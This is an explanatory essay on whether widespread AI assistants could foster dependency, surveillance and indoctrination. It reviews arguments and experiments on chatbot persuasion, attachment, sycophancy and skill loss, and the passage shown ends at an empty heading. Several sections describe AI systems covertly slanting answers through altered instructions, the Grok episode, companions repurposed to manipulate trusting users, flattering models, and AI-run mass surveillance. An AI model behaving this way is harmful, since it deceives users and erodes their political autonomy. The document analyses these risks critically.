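# Dependency, surveillance and indoctrination as political risks of widespread AI use: the argument and the evidence

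## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for their users. Several writers on technology and democracy argue that near-universal use of these programs would bring three political dangers. Citizens could come to depend on the assistants for information and decisions they used to handle themselves. Constant monitoring could become normal, since an assistant needs access to a good deal of a person's life to be much help with it. And whoever controls the assistants could use them to instil an ideology in a whole population. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, but they tend to appear together because one product could, in principle, cause all three harms.

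### One product, three harms

Suppose a woman connects an AI assistant to her email and calendar. At first she checks everything it does. A year later she reads only its summary of her mail, and she would struggle to say what the summary leaves out. By then the company that runs the assistant has access to a record of whom she writes to, when she sees her doctor and which party's newsletters she opens. Before an election, she asks the assistant which candidate for the state legislature would keep the local hospital open. The reply could favor one candidate by omitting facts, and she might never have heard of the person who chose that slant. The worry about indoctrination concerns years of slanted replies reaching millions of people from the same few companies, since a single reply would not indoctrinate anybody.

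Companies already sell assistants that could do most of this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched one called dots in September 2026; OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". In December the company opened them to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Сизов's *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (2026) reports that a dot draws on its owner's earlier ChatGPT conversations, connects to thousands of services, including Gmail and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, writes emails in the owner's name, and can log in to websites through a password manager. Owners can watch and stop its tasks.

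### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through a user's accounts and devices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) uses a similar definition and adds that the assistant should act in line with what its user expects. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, and it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it feeds in emails and web pages, turns some of the model's output into commands, and stores notes for later.

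Three features of agents matter for the political argument. The first is memory, which allows personalisation: tailoring what an AI says to data about the individual user. Memory may also make a user reluctant to start again with a rival, though the barrier need not be high. For example, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) moved participants to a chatbot the researchers had built. They asked those who already used AI to bring a "handoff document" written by their old assistant, so that the new one could pick up their preferences.

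Standing access is permission that stays in force until the user withdraws it, so data keeps flowing even when she isn't using the system. Because an agent can act, a slant in the system could affect her life without her reading any argument. For example, it might file one campaign's letters as junk. Persuasion research has largely not examined this ability to act. Velez and colleagues and the earlier experiments they review tested chatbots, which converse with users but don't manage their affairs.

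### Where a controller can intervene

There are two main ways to change what a model says. The quicker one is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator (the company running the product) gives a model and that users normally do not see. The software places these instructions ahead of the conversation, so an edit can reach every user almost at once, and the operator can remove it just as fast. The other is post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from bulk text. Developers reward some kinds of answer and discourage others, which affects the model's tone, what it refuses to do, and how it treats disputed questions. Post-training takes longer and costs more, but its results are stored in the model's numerical settings, where there is no written instruction for an employee to leak.

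In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could use either method to steer what millions of people believe. They also note that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders who keep sending it the same questions could detect a change.

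The controller could be a government, which might own the system or put legal or informal pressure on the company that does. It could also be the company itself, or someone who gains control of the company's system, such as an intruder or an employee acting without permission. A government could pressure every provider in its territory at once, while an intruder has to stay unnoticed. A company has competitors. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports on the contest between OpenAI's assistant and Meta's. A user who notices and dislikes the politics of one can switch to the other, if she is still able to.

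### How many people use AI

OpenAI publishes the largest user figures. In July 2026 it said it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. In December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cited a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February.

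Far fewer people have an agent. According to the same DoNews item, ChatGPT has just over 100 million paying users, about one in twelve of its users, and OpenAI offers dots only on paid plans. AI in general is already widespread, but at OpenAI at least, only a minority of users have an assistant that can read their mail and book a dentist appointment, so arguments that assume nearly everyone has one are about the future.

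### Dependency and ordinary reliance

People often rely on things without harm, as a driver relies on a mechanic. Reliance on AI becomes dependency when a person or institution cannot easily give it up or can no longer judge its output. Either condition can hold without the other. A translator may need AI to meet her deadlines and still spot every mistake it makes. A student who could easily stop using it may be unable to tell whether the essays it writes are any good. A benefits office that uses AI and has let go all the staff who knew the rules meets both conditions, so it is worse off than the translator or the student.

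Gabriel and colleagues warn of "material reliance and unhealthy dependence" and trace the danger to how many tasks people can hand over and how human the assistants seem. Establishing dependency in this sense requires evidence of what happens when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Heavy use alone does not establish it, so the adoption figures above are weak evidence for it.

### Surveillance and surveillance culture

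Lyon's *Surveillance* defines the term as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes of influence, management, protection or direction. By this definition, surveillance can be benign, as when health officials track an epidemic. The argument about AI concerns a less benign kind, the systematic collection and analysis of data about people to influence, manage or control them. Lyon distinguishes surveillance from spying, which involves secrecy and implies an enemy, and from monitoring, which means roughly the same as regular checking and carries less suggestion of power. Software can also carry out surveillance by assembling a profile from scattered data, without any operator paying attention to the person concerned.

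Under the narrower definition, an assistant's reading of a user's mail becomes surveillance when the company mines the mail to influence her or a state obtains it to monitor her. Reading it only to do her errands does not count. Whether the assistant is part of surveillance therefore depends largely on who else can access the data and for what purpose.

Surveillance culture is a condition in which people accept watching and being watched as an ordinary part of life. The term as used here comes from Lyon's *Surveillance Culture* (2017), which argued that two older phrases were no longer adequate. "Surveillance state" brings to mind intelligence agencies, and "surveillance society" still suggests organisations watching people from outside. Neither describes well the people who take part themselves, by fitting a dashboard camera, wearing a heart-rate monitor or looking up strangers on social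 media. Lyon attributes the general compliance to familiarity, fear and fun. An AI assistant that people install because they find it useful and like it fits this account better than Orwell's picture of surveillance imposed by the state.

A related term, the chilling effect, describes people refraining from lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching. It is in tension with surveillance culture, because people who have stopped minding surveillance have less reason to censor themselves. Both could occur in one country, among different people or on different subjects, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

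### Persuasion, manipulation and indoctrination

To persuade someone is to change what they believe or do by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deception or by bypassing a person's judgement. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their proposals into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential proposal, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates it with hidden influence. That definition suits software well but excludes nagging and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though they are usually done openly.

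The hard case for AI is a reply whose statements are all true and all favour the same side. The woman asking about her hospital can inspect the reasons she is given, but not the ones left out. If the assistant presents the reply as a fair summary, it deceives her, which makes the reply manipulation. The same facts from a chatbot that openly campaigns for a candidate would be persuasion.

Indoctrination is harder to define, and philosophers of education have argued over it for decades. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides their theories by whether they focus on what teachers teach, how they teach it, or how it affects the student, and each kind has a problem. If teaching an ideology is enough, then ordinary civics lessons that praise democracy count as indoctrination. If indoctrination requires a method that bypasses the student's reason, it is hard to account for indoctrinators who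 give arguments for the doctrine and rebuttals to its critics. Theories based on effects identify indoctrination by the dogmatism it produces, but a person who flatly refuses to take climate change denial seriously does not seem to have been wronged.

Theories that define indoctrination by its results are the most useful here, because they describe something a researcher could look for. Their supporters disagree on the details. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, reports the view of Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena that the indoctrinated person is closed-minded, too attached to a belief to weigh contrary reasons fairly. Siegel thinks the deeper fault is holding beliefs without regard to evidence. Both sides accept that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it. A workable definition based on both views is the sustained teaching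 of a doctrine so that the learner holds it without being open to contrary evidence.

An AI assistant can therefore have a political slant without indoctrinating its users. The Blog of the APA's *the limits of indoctrination talk* (2026) points out that even bare classroom walls shape students, and similarly no assistant can answer political questions without some point of view. An experiment in which a chatbot changes someone's mind in ten minutes measures persuasion, or perhaps manipulation, and if anything shows that the participant's mind was open. Evidence of indoctrination would have to show that people later keep the new belief despite good reasons to give it up.

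### How researchers measure effects

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign paid participants to a treatment, such as a persuasive chat, inside a questionnaire. A field experiment randomly assigns the treatment to people going about their ordinary activity. A natural experiment treats a change outside the researchers' control, such as a law that takes effect on only one side of a border, as if it had been assigned at random. Survey experiments have the advantage that participants are sure to see the argument, but they can mislead because people may never encounter it in daily life. Natural experiments observe real behaviour, but the two sides of the border may differ in ways other than the law.

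Researchers often report results in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely answers are spread, so that they can compare studies that used different questions. If answers follow a bell curve, someone in the middle who moves up by 0.36 SD ends up above about 64% of the original group. A move of 0.034 SD puts them above about 51%.

Those two numbers come from Velez and colleagues, who measured opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The larger is the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, and the smaller is the effect of eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments where they fitted. The effects were 0.49 and 0.05 points on the study's five-point scale, and 21 and 1 percentage points when the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote. (A rise from 40% to 42% is two percentage points, though it is a 5% increase.)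 How many votes a given effect in SDs would change depends on how many people start out close to the line between yes and no. Each estimate also has a margin of error. For the 1-point shift it ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true change could have been zero.

The last distinction is between the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment and the effect on those it reached. Suppose 100 people receive a chatbot with instructions to promote a policy, but only 50 encounter the argument. Support across all 100 rises by an average of 2 points compared with a similar group using an ordinary chatbot. If support did not change among the 50 who never encountered the argument, it must have risen by an average of 4 points among the other 50 (2 divided by 0.5). EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains the method and its main assumption, that assignment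 to the treatment group affects people only by leading them to encounter the argument. The same division turns Velez and colleagues' 0.034 SD into 0.068 SD, since assignment raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points.

The effect on people who encounter an argument indicates how persuasive it is. A government or company deciding whether to slant an assistant would care more about the effect across all users, because that figure includes people who never encounter the argument, such as those who only want help with a recipe.

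## How would widespread use of AI produce these harms?

Some writers who expect serious political harm from AI agents imagine a government or company that sets out to control people. Others think the harm could come, without anyone intending it, from helpful products, ordinary business incentives, or a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

### Go-betweens and friends

The simplest argument is that AI agents would mediate more of people's lives than earlier platforms do. A social media company can decide what people see on its own platform, but it has no control over their bank or their inbox. An agent that reads the mail, searches the web and pays the bills stands between its user and all of these services. If most people use agents from a few large companies, those companies could set the terms for nearly everything their customers do online, including how they learn about politics.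 This conclusion holds only while the market stays concentrated and switching is hard. Proponents expect a few firms to dominate because a few firms came to dominate earlier digital platforms.

Position gives a company the chance to influence people, but the attempt could still fail, as political microtargeting (advertising tailored to small groups of voters) mostly seems to have done. The case for expecting more from AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, runs as follows:

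1. One-way messages rarely change anyone's political beliefs, however well the sender targets them.
2. People do adjust their beliefs to fit those of someone they trust, or whose approval they want.
3. Winning that kind of trust used to take a great deal of one person's time, with no guarantee of success, so nobody could do it to millions.
4. A companion can do the same work at almost no cost per extra person.
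5. Therefore whoever controls companions could manipulate people on a scale that was previously impossible.

The controller could do this in three ways. First, a human manipulator might start a friendship online and leave the daily messages to an AI, stepping in only at decisive moments. A recruiter for an extremist group could keep up hundreds of these friendships, with each target believing she was writing to a person. Second, the manipulator could let an AI pose as a human being for the whole relationship. Third, the deception could begin long after the relationship does. A man might knowingly befriend an AI companion and talk to it every evening about his divorce. Two years later, somebody could buy the company and quietly change the companion's instructions, so that it starts trying to influence his politics while he still trusts it.

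A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves would hinder anyone who passes an AI off as a person, but it would not help the divorced man, who always knew he was talking to an AI. He needs protection against a change in the chatbot's owner or instructions. His case is also the most relevant to near-universal use, because a buyer would gain every existing customer at once, without having to build a relationship with any of them.

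The fourth premise is the least certain. People get attached to chatbots, even very simple ones, but attachment is only a precondition for manipulation. To test directly whether that attachment can be used to manipulate people, researchers would have to let people form a bond and then exploit it, which few ethics boards would allow.

### A ruler who needs fewer helpers

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the most extreme version of the claim about influence. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* compares AI agents with TikTok, which he worries could spread Chinese propaganda. He thinks an agent that got to know someone over years and used that knowledge to shape all their opinions would be "dramatically more powerful". He expects that much stronger AI could brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology its controller chose. A ruler could then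 keep people loyal under repression that would normally make them rebel.

As evidence, Amodei points to people who have fallen in love with today's chatbots and to "AI psychosis", in which users seem to lose touch with reality during long conversations. These cases suggest that a chatbot can strongly influence some people, but they don't show that whoever controls it could choose in advance what users come to believe, or that this would work on the majority who never develop such an attachment.

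His separate argument about repression is stronger. Autocrats have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse to do terrible things. If AI systems do the work, that limit disappears. This holds only if the systems obey. Developers could train them to refuse certain orders, but a ruler who controlled the training could presumably remove the refusals.

Surveillance by software would also cost less than surveillance by people. Page (2026) reports in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's political police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near its end, or about one watcher for every 60 of the country's roughly 16 million inhabitants. A state could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen. Amodei adds that powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He doubts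 that existing law would prevent this even in the United States. Recording conversations on street corners is probably constitutional there, and until now the government could not have made sense of so many recordings.

Amodei assumes an AI system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January he thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further off. But reading and sorting ordinary conversations takes much less ability, so his surveillance argument could hold even if his brainwashing argument is wrong.

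He ranks the possible culprits, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then other autocracies that have large data centres, and then AI companies, including by implication his own, Anthropic. It competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason for some caution about the order. Companies lack a state's police and legal authority, but he says they could use their products to brainwash their customers.

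### Harm that nobody intends

Good intentions may not be enough to prevent these harms. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma: modern life requires more decisions than people can think through, so those who refuse AI help risk falling behind those who accept it, but accepting it lets somebody else's priorities into their choices.

The argument builds on an older debate about nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing any others. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, has suggested using AI to tailor them to individuals. Koralus thinks tailoring would remove an important check, which is that people who receive the same nudge can compare notes and complain about it. Everyone in a firm gets the same pension form, but if an assistant warns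 one man about sugary drinks and not his neighbour, the two have no shared experience to argue about. A general notice that the assistant may contain nudges would be of little use, much like a cookie banner on a website.

An AI assistant can nudge its user on any subject, at any time, and this scale makes the harms worse. Its advice also rests on built-in assumptions about how the world works. People who always follow the advice have fewer chances to discover where those assumptions are wrong, and a society in which everyone follows it learns less from experience. Koralus says the result could be a kind of "soft totalitarianism", even if the designers mean well.

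The weak point in this argument is its assumption that nudges work. Koralus cites a reanalysis that found no remaining evidence for them after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Koralus uses it to rebut Sunstein's view that nudging is unavoidable, but it also counts against the fear of soft totalitarianism. If ordinary nudges barely affect anyone, AI versions would have to be far more effective to threaten self-government. The point about learning is unaffected, since it requires only that people take the advice they asked for.

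*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes two further effects that need no bad actor. One is a narrowing of public debate. Post-training rewards answers that are helpful and uncontroversial, which also makes them more alike. If officials, journalists and voters all use a few similar models to write and think, they may end up describing problems in the same few ways. Research on the news media suggests that this matters, because the media influence people less by changing their minds than by determining which issues get attention and what counts as the problem. Rival newspapers can criticize a slanted article publicly, but chats are private, so fewer people can notice a slant in them.

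Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that companies have a reason to build models that produce original ideas, since scientists want them. They think the incentive is much weaker for government letters, legal work and everyday questions, where customers prefer safe and consistent language.

AI assistants can also harden their users' beliefs. Companies train assistants partly on user approval, and users like to hear that they are right. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the incentive to flatter remains. They add that an assistant with long-term memory may side with its user more and more over time. In their view, this would become a problem for society only if assistants displace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, most people use memory and personalisation,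 and companies gain more by keeping users than by correcting them.

Narrowing and hardening could occur together. Suppose two neighbours disagree about rent control, and each one's assistant tells her that her view is reasonable. Both assistants raise the same two or three considerations, and neither mentions a land tax. The neighbours are now further from agreeing and are considering fewer options.

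Neither effect is indoctrination, since hardening teaches no particular doctrine and narrowing leaves people free to reconsider. A controller would also struggle to indoctrinate people through flattery, because an assistant that agrees with everybody can't convert dissenters. It would have to win their trust by agreeing with them and then change direction, like the divorced man's companion.

### A state that needs its citizens less

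In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument that does not depend on AI persuading anyone. Governments look after their citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

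The main evidence comes from "rentier states", countries whose governments live on oil money or similar income. These governments collect little tax from their people and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI came to do most of the work in an economy, any government could be in a similar position, funded by taxes on AI profits. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or side with a crowd. Elections might continue, but the government would face fewer consequences for ignoring citizens.

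The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, so oil's effect on politics may depend heavily on the institutions a country has beforehand. The argument also describes a future economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and their mechanism would take effect only as that share fell a long way.

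They also warn that obvious remedies could backfire. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income from the proceeds. That would protect people from poverty but make them depend on the state for their living, without the state depending on them in return. Similarly, a government with the power to protect citizens from harmful AI content would have more control over what they read.

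These harms can arise without anyone planning them. Companies lobby against rules that would reduce their profits, states race one another to adopt AI, and individuals use it because it helps them.

### How the harms could feed one another

The three harms would be more serious if each one made the others worse. Take the woman who let an assistant manage her email. The more she hands over, the more its maker knows about her. That knowledge makes the assistant more useful and harder to leave, and it also gives the company a better idea of what would influence her. The company could then use its influence to make her more reliant on the assistant. The assistant might encourage her to connect her bank account, describe a rival product as unsafe, or give a one-sided summary of a bill to limit data collection.

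Koralus describes a version of this loop that works without deliberate steering. People find out what they value partly by making decisions. Someone who leaves most decisions to an assistant may gradually adopt its criteria, and then apply them when deciding whether to keep using it.

A similar loop could run through a whole country. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, citizens who lost power in one area could often win it back through another. When the rich captured a government, for example, mass movements and the threat of unrest could force concessions. The researchers worry that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage at the same time. Wealth from AI would buy political influence, surveillance would break up the groups that might object, and control over information would keep others from noticing. Georgetown Security Studies Review's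 *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that the process starts earlier, with loneliness. If people spend their evenings with AI companions, they take less part in the unions, churches and clubs through which citizens organise, so a regime has less opposition to suppress.

A loop of this kind doesn't necessarily make reliance grow without limit. Suppose each increase in reliance leads, through data and influence, to another increase half as large. The total approaches twice the first increase and goes no higher (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Reliance would grow without limit only if the increases didn't shrink quickly enough. Koralus and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give reasons to expect each link in the loop, but they don't estimate how strong any of the links are.

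One of these harms can also occur without leading to the next. An assistant that kept all its data on a user's phone could leave her just as dependent without sending the company any data about her. A law could allow companies to hold personal data to run users' errands but forbid them to use it for political messages.

### Where the authors disagree

Writers disagree about whether these harms require someone to misuse AI. If misuse is the main danger, honest leaders and close supervision of the people in charge would prevent much of the harm. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the whole decline could happen under honest leaders. Amodei concentrates on misuse but also takes unintended harm seriously. He wonders whether ordinary business incentives might leave people "addicted" to AI, or "puppeted" by systems that tell them what to do and say all day.

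Writers also differ over whether to fear governments or companies more. Amodei fears the Chinese state most and wants democracies to arm themselves with AI against it, though he would forbid them to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues pay more attention to companies. Developers write rules for how their models handle sensitive subjects, and a government that buys a model usually gets those rules with it. A small country's ministries could end up following the values of a foreign firm that none of its voters chose. Protecting against companies could increase the danger from governments, because a state strong enough to control the AI companies might also be able to demand their data.

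Finally, the accounts concern different AI systems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all of the failures they describe are already visible to some degree, so experiments on existing chatbots test their claims about belief fairly directly. Those experiments are weaker evidence about Amodei's prediction, which is about far more capable systems with years of information about their users. A small effect today would not refute his prediction, but it would leave it with little direct support.

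### The case for the opposite conclusion

AI might instead make citizens harder to control. Politicians and large companies have always been able to pay for researchers and lawyers, whom most voters can't afford. Page argues that AI makes such expertise cheap. A voter could ask an AI agent whether a minister's claim fits the evidence and whether the minister said the opposite last year. Politicians who expected such checks would have a reason to make fewer dubious claims, which would benefit even people who never check.

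In one experiment that Page cites, with about 3,000 participants, those who used AI to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search. Any advantage over searching would therefore have to come from convenience, if people ask an assistant things they would never have bothered to look up.

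Citizens can also use software to watch the powerful. In 2016 Brazilian activists started a project to check the expenses of members of parliament. Their program, Rosie, flags suspicious claims and publishes them. Rosie, which is older than today's chatbots, did work that would have taken volunteers a very long time.

Competition is the most direct answer to the fear of indoctrination. Anyone who wanted to instil one ideology in everyone would have to control every assistant people might use, or at least keep them from comparing answers. Many companies can train capable models, and the cost of running them is falling. Some developers let anyone download their models, so a country, a university or a group of volunteers can run and modify its own. Agents could make it easier to leave a company by carrying a user's contacts and preferences to a rival. A personal agent might also hide the user's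 digital traces, or warn them when another firm's chatbot seemed to be manipulating them.

Some of the pessimists' own points support this view. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that an assistant that understood a user's values could explain her opponents' arguments in terms she found convincing. Koralus thinks developers could build assistants that, like a good philosophy tutor, raise the questions a user has missed and leave the answer to her. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, people who lose their power as workers could still boycott a company as customers. Societies also adapted to the printing press and the internet, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that societies may have much less time to adapt to AI.

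Page's optimistic scenario requires agents to serve the individuals who use them, and competition and transparency to limit how far companies can bias what the agents tell people. Most of the pessimists would accept that things could go well under those conditions, so the dispute is about whether they will be met. Downloadable models help, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that they still run on chips from a handful of suppliers, and that institutions tend to buy whatever is easiest to install. Amodei argues that defences against AI propaganda and surveillance will work only if the defenders have comparable AI. He adds that even a balance of power between countries could leave each government free to repress its own people.

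The optimistic case is therefore much stronger for a democracy with an open market than for a country whose government decides which assistants people may use. Page seems to accept this, since his bad scenario is a Stasi with an agent for every citizen.

### The empirical premises

The arguments rest on claims that evidence could support or undermine:

| Premise | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
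|---|---|---|
| People come to rely on AI so much that they can't easily stop, or can't judge what it tells them | Koralus | Users switch readily and catch mistakes |
| AI lets a state watch far more people with far fewer staff | Amodei; Page, in his bad scenario | Human staff remain the bottleneck |
| Surveillance weakens political opposition | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues; Georgetown Security Studies Review | People who know they are watched protest as much as before |
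| AI can change political views in everyday use, and the change lasts | Amodei | Effects are small outside experiments, or fade |
| AI persuades better when it knows its users or has their trust | Amodei; the argument about companions | Personal data and long acquaintance add little |
| Many people depend on a few similar models, which flatter them | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Models differ widely, or often correct their users |
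| Governments heed citizens less when they need them less | Kulveit and colleagues | Democracies stay responsive when their revenue comes from elsewhere |
| Citizens use AI to check politicians, and can leave a slanted assistant | Page | Few people check, or all the available assistants share the slant |

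## Are people becoming dependent on AI, and does it affect them as citizens?

People can depend on AI emotionally, as when a teenager misses a chatbot she regards as a friend, or cognitively, as when an accountant loses a skill or stops checking the figures. Institutions can depend on it too. A ministry, for example, might be unable to pay pensions without one company's software. Researchers have studied attachment in trials lasting up to a month, and loss of skill mostly in sessions of a few minutes. They have hardly studied institutional dependence, and the claim that any of these kinds of dependence affects politics rests mainly on argument.

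### Attachment

A third of young people have used AI as a companion, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or results from using it. Few respondents were isolated, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

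*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end of the month, heavier users were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

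The March 2025 version reported that, with daily use held constant, people who used a voice became less dependent than those who typed. But the voices led people to talk for longer, so the two groups were not fully comparable. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial is therefore weak evidence that any particular design causes dependency.

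In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely by adjusting a language model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The five versions ranged from one that claimed feelings and shared confidences to one that was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Even so, people who had a warm version were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points in each case. The month of conversations did not measurably improve their wellbeing.

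Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who used the cold versions of the chatbot, so warmth explains only part of it. Warmth led to about one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when combined with conversations about personal matters. Participants who discussed British policy debates instead of their own lives relied on the chatbot less, by almost 9 points out of 100. If that holds more widely, people are less likely to become attached to a chatbot by discussing politics with it than by discussing personal matters.

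The most direct way to test whether people depend on AI is to take it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 SD) and saw more people in person (by 0.18 SD). Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they regained access.

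The participants seem to have coped well. Their working hours did not change noticeably, and at the follow-up they felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group did. However, the researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who most needed it. Working hours also don't measure how much people got done. The results lend some support to the argument in Georgetown Security Studies Review that AI displaces human company, although asking a colleague for help is very different from joining an organization such as a union.

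### Flattery

Sycophantic chatbots, which tell people what they want to hear, may be harder to give up. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more balanced AI. Those who used the flattering AI were less willing to repair the conflict, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. One reason may be that it mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. However, saying they would use it again does not show that they were dependent on it.

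A longer trial found modest changes in how people felt about one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or argumentative AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering AI were still more willing to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

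The political worry about flattering AI is that it hardens people's beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single flattering conversation left people with more extreme political views. In their own trial, three weeks of flattery had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, but the conversations were about topics such as careers and relationships. The evidence is clearer that companies have a commercial incentive to make AI flattering. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, and they tended to say that it understood them best.

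### Lost skills and unchecked answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first twelve. The researchers had supplied it with every solution, so people could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

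That comparison was somewhat unfair. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who could not do fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. A second experiment, with 667 people, screened them before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The results also depended on how people had used the assistant:

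| What participants in the second experiment did | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked mainly for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the AI | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so copying answers may not have caused the poor results, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The final problems also came right after the assistant was removed, and participants weren't paid more for solving them, so some may have given up out of annoyance. Liu and colleagues point to similar results in schools, where students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version built to tutor them did less harm. Both sets of results suggest that people lose practice when AI does the work for them, and lose less when it helps them do the work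 themselves.

A person can also stop checking answers without losing any skill. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. Everyday assistants are right much more often, and accepting an answer from a reliable source is usually sensible. The experiments therefore show that people can follow bad advice when they should have said they didn't know, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

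### What happens in real conversations

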